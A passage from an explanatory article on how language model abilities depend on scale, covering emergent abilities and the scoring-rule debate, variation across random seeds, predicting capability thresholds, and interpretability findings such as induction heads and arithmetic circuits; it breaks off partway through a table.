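A model with ten times as many parameters could therefore learn facts roughly 14 times rarer. Three families of published models showed a similar trend on real facts, though its steepness differed between families. The measure of frequency in that test was a fact's popularity on Wikipedia. A simple maths task, calculating the slope of a line, also had a threshold.

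Developers can also raise the frequency of some facts by removing others from the training data. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of them, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the model recalled 40% of the full set. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was almost zero. With real Wikipedia biographies, halving the collection quadrupled the number of facts learned. Adding short summaries of the key facts, which fit more repetitions into the same amount of text, increased the number of facts learned up to twentyfold.

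The threshold is a problem for anyone who uses small models to choose training data. A small model may learn nothing from a specialised collection that would help a large one, and Gu and colleagues warn that the small model's score may then predict little or nothing about the large model's. In principle, a researcher could compensate by making the material more common in the small experiment. By their formula, a model a hundred times smaller than its target would need each fact to appear about 200 times as often. Nobody has shown that this gives reliable rankings, and such an increase would be impossible for material that already makes up more than 0.5% of the text.

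Making one task more frequent in a training mixture also makes others less frequent, because the shares have to add up to 100%. In the example with two tasks, the common task lost its fourth feature. A developer can accept this tradeoff for a few known tasks, such as answering questions about a company's products. But ordinary text contains a huge number of rare tasks, and no mixture can make them all common. A larger model can learn more of them at once, including ones that nobody thought to add.

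## Abilities that appear suddenly with size

When only larger models learn a task, tests on models of increasing size may show no progress and then a jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

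One of their examples is arithmetic. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, includes one in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the 13-billion-parameter model did far better. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters. Other abilities appeared at very different sizes:

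| Ability | Models | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on MMLU (academic questions) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Gaining from written-out steps in 8-digit addition, after training on them | LaMDA | 40 million |

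These abilities are the hardest to study with small models, because models below the threshold size don't have them. If every model researchers can afford to train scores zero on a task, they can't use the score to tell which of two training datasets is better, and there is no working mechanism for them to look for.

Researchers can also blame a model's design when the real problem is its size. On the word-meaning test, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the ordinary one-directional design, but only at 540 billion parameters.

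The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be the reason. A threshold therefore applies only to one family of models trained in one way, and later models may gain the same ability at a much smaller size.

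### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave a simpler explanation. The models may improve steadily while the score doesn't. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, its chance of getting a whole answer of L tokens right is

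p^L

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Increasing per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 points to the score, while increasing it from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large a step, adds 49 points. Someone who looked only at the score would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

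Tests with few questions make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.50 chance of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in 1,000 fully right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. When the researchers instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but generated many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although real tokens are neither independent nor equally difficult.

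Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single token. A model gets a point on these tests if it gives the right option more probability than any other. With two options, that probability must pass 50%, so an improvement from 45% to 49% doesn't change the score. If the probability passes 50% on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored several LaMDA results with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in image-recognition networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

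Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had listed as emergent. That share means less if most BIG-Bench tests use one of these rules. Chance may also have produced some of the jumps, since about 220 tests, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations where one could appear. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the published jumps appear to be illusions.

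If they are right, small-model research is much more promising, because a model that scores zero can still show measurable progress. Heineman and colleagues used the same idea to rank training data by the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, instead of the number of answers they got right.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among models that scored near chance. But they couldn't use the loss to predict the size at which scores would rise. A smooth per-token loss curve helps predict a score only if someone can extrapolate the curve and convert the result into that score.

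That conversion can be difficult. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a test of unscrambling words, the number of wrong tokens had little correlation with exact match. Arithmetic has a similar problem. If the right answer is 4,237, then 4,238 and 9,237 both have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. Jason Wei has argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). In the same article, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the explanation doesn't predict which scores will jump.

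Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option. Both measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

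### Training the same model 200 times

Most of the curves in this debate come from one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of the same small transformers, changing only the random seed. In one task, with 200 seeds at each size, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. In a second task, with 250 seeds, they learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The largest addition model had only about 42 million parameters in its layers.

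At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. In some runs, the model learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and in others it failed almost completely. As model size increased, the share of successful runs and their performance both rose, mostly gradually.

An invented example shows how this can look like a sudden ability. Suppose the chance of success at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many seeds rises in a straight line. But someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other cases, the score goes up and then down again.

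Zhao and colleagues found both gradual and sudden improvement as models grew. On the counting task, the models with seed 93 showed a sharp jump, while those with seed 205 improved along a nearly straight line. Neither seed is special, because the same seed gives unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes, making each curve a series of separate random draws.

There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than most single runs would suggest. In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or were wide enough for two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs at that size still failed, and success became the most common result only in larger models. On the counting task, one-layer models never learned to handle longer sequences at any width, although they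 were nearly perfect on sequences of familiar length.

### Do the clusters come from the scoring rule?

To check whether exact match had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these values over all answers. The runs still formed two clusters.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. Schaeffer and colleagues blamed nonlinear scoring rules as well as discontinuous ones, and p^L is nonlinear even though it is a continuous function of p. Scoring only the worst token is still harsh. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because mistakes are rare, so an average over all tokens would hide them.

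Their experiment with real language models gives better evidence, because it uses the ordinary loss. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 different sets of random numbers for each mixture.

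| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing would give 25%, so a model near 0% has failed to learn that it should answer with one of the four options. The sudden gain here is mainly in the ability to use the test's format, with some recovered knowledge as well. With 10% MMLU questions, the loss on the test also formed two clusters, and a statistical test put the odds that a single cluster would look like this by chance at less than one in 1,000. The loss on the training text formed only one cluster, so it gave no sign that the models differed so much.

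The larger Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached at least about 25% in every run on the 10% mixture. That fits the idea that success becomes more likely with size, but size wasn't the only difference, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one twice. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the larger model's runs per mixture, 80 in the main text and 20 in an appendix. All the runs of each model started from the same trained lower layers, so they differed less than models trained from scratch would.

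A third experiment tested how models turn English statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker has to move "does", which belongs to the main clause. A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fit both rules, although other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. With 80 seeds per size, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules, which means that they applied neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

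Larger models aren't always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, widening four-layer models first lowered the average score and then raised it, although the successful runs kept improving as width increased.

These results show that Wei and colleagues were right that a model may either have an ability or lack it, at least for some tasks. But the size at which an ability first appears in a single series of runs is weak evidence of the size it requires. Schaeffer and colleagues were also right that a smooth change underlies the jump. In these experiments, it is mainly a change in the chance that a run succeeds, which a better scoring rule can't reveal from only one run.

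### What a model learns when the ability appears

A seed could determine the outcome in several ways. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training.

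Their tasks were simple. In one, the prompt gives a string of tokens and then repeats all but the last one, which the model must supply. In others, the model continues a numbered list or works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The researchers counted an ability as present if the model's most likely next token was correct.

All models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the time varied a lot between seeds. In each run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose steeply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because the measure is the probability of a single token.

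The jump came when certain attention heads changed what they drew information from. Before it, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy. (Pairs like this are known as induction circuits.)

To test whether these patterns cause the ability, Baherwani and colleagues copied them into an earlier saved copy of the model. They ran a prompt through the first saved copy that could do the task and recorded how strongly each head attended to each token. Then they ran the same prompt through the previous saved copy, which couldn't do the task, but replaced one head's attention pattern with the recorded one. They tried each head separately and picked the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the right token. Replacing all 16 patterns together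 closed the gap between the two copies, and replacing fewer helped less.

The earlier copy therefore already had nearly everything it needed for the task except attention to the right parts of the prompt. The test somewhat favours this conclusion, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and the recorded patterns already point towards the answer. When they repeated the search with different prompts for the repetition task, the sets of important heads in the 410-million-parameter models overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. Some of the heads clearly serve the task in general, but many seem to matter only for a particular prompt.

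### Why some patterns are hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, the input is a row of 16 digits, each a one or a zero, and each output depends on whether a fixed set of three inputs contains an odd number of ones. The model has to learn which three. A small transformer made no progress for a long time, then suddenly learned one output, then another. Models trained with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

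The number of possible sets of inputs may explain the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs from 16, and 12,870 ways to choose 8. With 32 inputs, there are about 600 million ways to choose 16, but only 32 ways to choose one and one way to choose all of them. In the experiments, sets of about half the inputs were the hardest to learn. With 32 inputs, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except when each output depended on one input or on all of them.

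When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right inputs, the delay disappeared, so finding the pattern was evidently the hard part. A model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on sets of 8 inputs out of 16 now learned the task in under 1,000.

This may explain why larger models succeed more often. Baherwani and colleagues think that each attention head searches for patterns more or less independently, so more heads make finding the right one more likely. If each head had a 5% chance, at least one of 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 heads 81% of the time. More heads did help in both of their artificial tasks. But more layers made the task with ones and zeros harder, so on this account the advantage comes from width rather than from size in general.

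It's also compatible with Huang and colleagues' account, in which common tasks overwrite what a small network has learned about rare ones, because a pattern can be both hard to find and hard to keep. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for models with more than a billion parameters or for more advanced abilities.

It may be easier to predict when an ability will appear from a model's internals than from its scores. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, and recorded when each one developed a head that attends to the previous token. The order in which the models developed this head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to continue repeated sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head typically appeared 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of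 the training run. But the method works only if researchers already know which component has to come first, and nobody knows that for most of the abilities on Wei's list.

### How common are smooth curves?

Sudden jumps are only one of the ways in which test scores can be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related test scores to loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 showed one of five patterns:

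- The score got worse as the loss improved.
- It rose and fell.
- It improved, but with a lot of noise.
- It showed no trend.
- It stayed flat and then jumped.

The same task sometimes behaved differently in different studies. Ten of the tasks also appear in a later study by Magnusson and colleagues, which compared 25 sets of training data. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell as the loss improved in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in the later one. The studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the later study showed no trend, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. The earlier study, which covered a wider range, did show a trend.

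Some of the irregular curves may come from random seeds. Zhao and colleagues suggest this explanation for BIG-Bench scores that rise and fall with size, since single runs at different sizes can land in either the successful or the failing cluster. The share of predictable tasks might be higher with more runs per size. The 39% describes one collection of tasks and models, so it isn't an estimate for language models in general.

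Researchers can also predict scores without assuming that every task follows the same kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to predict how scores on 66 tasks would develop. It was trained on the training histories of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and its accuracy predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. A standard S-shaped curve, fitted to each task separately, was off by 3.6 points, even though it used the model's true future loss. The network also predicted more accurately than the fitted curves on models quite unlike those it was trained on, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

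However, it requires data from the first 20% of the target model's own training run, so it is useful for deciding whether to continue an expensive run but not whether to start one.

### Using many small runs

Researchers who use small models as proxies are more likely to detect such an ability if they train more of them. If 10% of runs at some size learn an ability, it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. This can be feasible because a model with a tenth of the target's parameters, trained on a tenth as many tokens, takes about a hundredth of the compute, so 22 runs take less than a quarter of the compute of one run at the target size.

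Researchers can also compare a successful small run with failed runs that had the same data and settings, which is much more informative than comparing a small model with a large one. They can also measure how fast the share of successful runs rises with model size.

Measuring that share precisely takes many more runs than finding one success. If 2 runs out of 20 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If all the runs fail, the model may be below the minimum capacity, or the researchers may have been unlucky. Even if 200 runs all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Researchers using this approach also need to know which ability to test for.

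The evidence for this advice comes mostly from tiny models and simple tasks. The largest models Zhao and colleagues trained more than once had 1.5 billion parameters, and those runs started from a model that was already largely trained. Luck probably also affects which abilities much larger models learn, but these experiments can't show how much.

### Predicting a threshold by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on the task itself, is a cheaper way to get information from models below a threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher training loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models can do the task after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on more examples moves the threshold further toward weaker models.

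Snell and colleagues described the score as flat until the loss L falls below a threshold E, and then rising in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

They fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, on different numbers of examples D. Then they fitted a curve for how the threshold moves:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

To predict when a model could do a task without fine-tuning, the researchers extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They found the actual threshold using larger models from the same family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

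On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then left out the better-trained copies to see how early they could have predicted successfully.

| Task | Compute needed to pass the threshold, relative to the best model used for the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
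| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These methods predict only a short way ahead. OpenAI has predicted a larger model's test results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but only for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree.

An error of 0.1 is also large in terms of compute. By the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need nearly four times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1. A prediction could therefore count as successful and still be wrong by almost as much as the longest lead, although many of the actual errors were much smaller. Each size also had only one training run. If thresholds vary between seeds as much as they do in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, another run of the same 7-billion-parameter model might have passed them earlier or later.

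The method could still help choose training data. In a single comparison, Snell and colleagues tried it on two versions of the same model family, trained on different text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, none of which could yet beat chance on MMLU, they correctly predicted which version would do so first.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a harder set of programming problems. The three Llama 2 models they tried, with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, each solved less than 0.2% of the problems. After fine-tuning these models, they predicted that the ability to solve such problems would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size, so they could not check the forecast.

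## Mechanisms found inside small models

Forecasts like those of Snell and colleagues can be right about when a model gains an ability even if no one knows how the model does the task. To find out how, researchers often look inside tiny models, which have fewer parts to trace. But a large model might do the same task by different steps, or it might contain the mechanism found in the tiny model and hardly use it.

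### How an induction head copies text

If an article mentions Amelia Okafor and later says "Amelia", a good guess for the next word is "Okafor". Many transformers make this guess with a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "A B ... A":

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. B now carries a mark that A came before it.
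2. At the second A, a head in a later layer looks for a token with the mark "preceded by A". It finds B and makes B more likely as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. The rule works for any two tokens, even ones that never appeared together in the training text. Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021, in transformers that had two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately). These models were simple enough that the researchers could work out the steps from the parameters. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues identified as the bottleneck for repeating a string belong to the same pair of heads.

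Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning usually means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. They measured it more broadly, as how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

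"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training. At roughly the same time, the gap between the model's loss on the 50th token and its lower loss on the 500th jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models can't form one, and their gap grew very little.

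The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement comes from small models. Olsson and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time in models with up to six layers. In the models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They also changed the design so that a single head had access to the token before each one, information that normally comes from a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

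For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations between induction heads and in-context learning, based on about 15 saved copies of each model, and no results from switching off heads. They noted that other kinds of heads that work in pairs might have formed at the same time and produced much of the in-context learning, and that larger models have more room for such heads. They advised caution about extrapolating across sizes.

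It is also less certain that the large models use the same steps. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in them by behaviour, showing each model a random string of tokens twice and checking which heads helped to repeat it. GPT-2 seems to have a second way of repeating tokens, where the earlier head passes on the position of the first A and the later head moves one place forward from it. Some heads that passed the test in the 13-billion-parameter model could do more than copy, including one that matched words between English, French and German sentences. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a broader role, but there are too few of them to show how much of in-context learning the heads explain.

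### Other heads matter more in larger models

Copying isn't enough for every task. If a prompt gives "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", the answer is "short", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Two research groups have found attention heads that seem to handle such cases by encoding the task itself, here "give the opposite". Adding these heads' combined output, called a function vector, to the model's internal state can make the model do the task without any useful examples in the prompt.

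In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled 1% to 20% of each model's heads by replacing each disabled head's output with its average. Then they tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in every prompt.

Function vector heads also tend to score highly as induction heads, which complicates the comparison. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads, ignoring this overlap, accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads. When they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did only about as much damage as disabling random ones. Disabling function vector heads lowered accuracy a lot even when they spared the top induction heads. The gap between the effects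 of disabling each kind of head widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

Induction heads scored about as well on the repeated-string test in large models as in small ones, but they mattered less for learning from examples in the large models. Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have correctly predicted that large models contain induction heads, but would have overestimated their importance.

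Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although this advantage shrank as models grew. Long texts often repeat names and phrases, so it makes sense that copying helps on this measure.

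The two kinds of heads also seem to be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps (roughly 2 billion tokens) and function vector heads after about 16,000 (roughly 34 billion). Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model learn the more complex function vector heads. If so, induction heads could be important for how a large model learns even though the finished model can do most tasks without them. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, which Yin and Steinhardt left to future work.

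The measured strength of function vector heads showed no clear trend with model size, although the damage from disabling them did. The heads were very weak in the 70-million-parameter model, which may be too small for them, but they were also weak in Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Tiny transformers trained only on modular addition, the wrap-around addition in one of Huang and colleagues' invented tasks, learn a surprisingly elegant method. The network represents each number as an angle, as on a clock face, and adds angles with trigonometric identities such as

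cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

The network gives each possible answer a score, which is highest when the answer's angle matches the total. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one circle is too imprecise, because the answers next to the right one score almost as high. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds.

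Suppose there are 100 numbers and an answer's score on each circle is the cosine of its error in degrees. On the slowest circle, an answer that is wrong by one is off by 3.6 degrees and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. On circles that turn 7 and 37 times as fast, the same wrong answer scores 0.905 and −0.685. Its three scores add up to 1.22, compared with 3 for the right answer.

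Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this method in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models added two numbers from 0 to 99. They represented each number as a position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a straight line. The numbers 37 and 137 fall at the same point on a circle with period 100, but at different points on the line. Together, the circles and the line form a kind of helix.

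Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it one addition problem and inserting its internal state for a number from another problem. This raised the score of the other problem's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the number's position on the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while inserting a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring information about the two numbers together. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

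This is good evidence that the models represent numbers in this way, but weaker evidence that they do trigonometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, which is where the trigonometry would happen. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Even one-layer networks sometimes learn a different method for modular addition, known as the "pizza" algorithm, so tiny models don't provide a single mechanism to look for in larger ones.

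Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3 models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They found a "bag of heuristics" in individual neurons of the feed-forward layers, rather than a single method. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of Llama3-8B's accuracy. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule, although they counted overlaps only a little above 60% as matches.

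The two accounts may partly overlap. A neuron that responds when both numbers are odd could get that information from the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the important neurons in GPT-J responded in waves with the same periods as the helix. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one algorithm or just add up many rough clues. Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like features only part of a more complex mechanism.

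A larger model can do clock arithmetic differently from a small one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about cycles, such as the months of the year. To find the month eight months after September, a tiny network trained on the task could add directly on a circle of 12. Llama first adds 9 and 8 in base 10 to get 17, then converts 17 to 5, or May. It uses the same addition mechanism for cycles of 7, 12 and 24. This seems sensible for a model that has already learned ordinary addition, whereas a network trained only on modular addition has nothing to reuse. Llama shares the periodic features found in small networks, but not their one-step algorithm. The researchers don't claim that other large models work the same way.

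### Periodic patterns are weak evidence

Finding these waves in a large model does not show that it adds in the same way as a tiny one. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. The same waves appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model.

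They then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance after training on the same text, even though its wave with period 10 was stronger. Such a wave means that the average embedding differs between last digits, but individual numbers can vary so much around those averages that the groups overlap.

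Numbers whose remainders are easy to read in this way have been found in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, a far wider range than any other comparison in this area covers. This shows how the models store numbers, but not how they add them. Showing that a model uses what it stores requires an intervention, such as the one on GPT-J.

The 2026 paper *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also suggests that the proposed circuits might be incidental to how the models add. Carrying a digit is essential to ordinary addition and difficult even for leading models, but nobody had shown that a model's internal signals about carries affect its answers. The objection seems weaker for numbers below 100, since a circle with period 100 can turn 27 + 35 into 62 without a separate carrying step. But longer numbers usually take several tokens, so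 a model has to pass the carry from one token's calculation to another's.

### The same task in models of different sizes

Comparing models from one family is a more direct test, because they share a design and training data. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied one most closely, in which the model completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Ann gave a book to". All the models except the smallest learned to prefer "Tom", and they did it in much the same way:

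1. Some heads detect that "Ann" has already appeared. Induction heads help with this.
2. Other heads use that information to steer later heads away from "Ann".
3. A last group copies "Tom" to the output, while another lowers the probability of the repeated name.

To check this, they measured how much of the influence on each step came from the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. After the circuit formed, the share stayed fairly stable for the rest of training.

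The individual heads changed much more. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head abruptly stopped copying names after about 30 billion training tokens, but the model could still do the task. Larger models also used more components. Across the four tasks, the correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, though it was based on only about six model sizes. The 160-million-parameter model also lacked a type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated tokens. Knowing which heads do what in a small model is therefore of little use in a large one, though a description of the steps may still be right.

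This is encouraging, but the tasks were chosen partly because small models can do them. Larger models were hardly any better at them and had little need for a new method. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow more solutions, so they might show a different pattern. Results may also vary between model families. The heads that lower the probability of repeated names help Pythia models with this task, but in the original study of GPT-2 they made performance worse.

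For some tasks, small models have no mechanism to compare with the one in a large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The researchers scored three sizes of Chinchilla in two ways, by the letter the model chose and by the answer text to which it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

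| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to letters. It also failed on artificial questions that required no knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the task is hard. This explanation fits Huang and colleagues' account of rare tasks.

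Methods developed on small models also worked on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. When it answered multiple-choice questions, 32 of its more than 5,000 attention heads, together with 13 feed-forward layers, accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to choosing the correct letter. Some of these heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output.

These heads were harder to understand than to find. They seemed to pick out something like "the second item in a list", which should work for any labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the effect. Chinchilla itself did badly with the labels 1 to 4.

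### Five ways in which two mechanisms can match

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five meanings of the claim that two models have "the same" mechanism. The last column applies them to the evidence so far and to Trott's own test.

| Type of match | What the two models share | Evidence across sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters |
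| Developmental | The point in training when the components appear | Previous-token heads at about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where the components are, such as the middle layers | Varies, even between random seeds |
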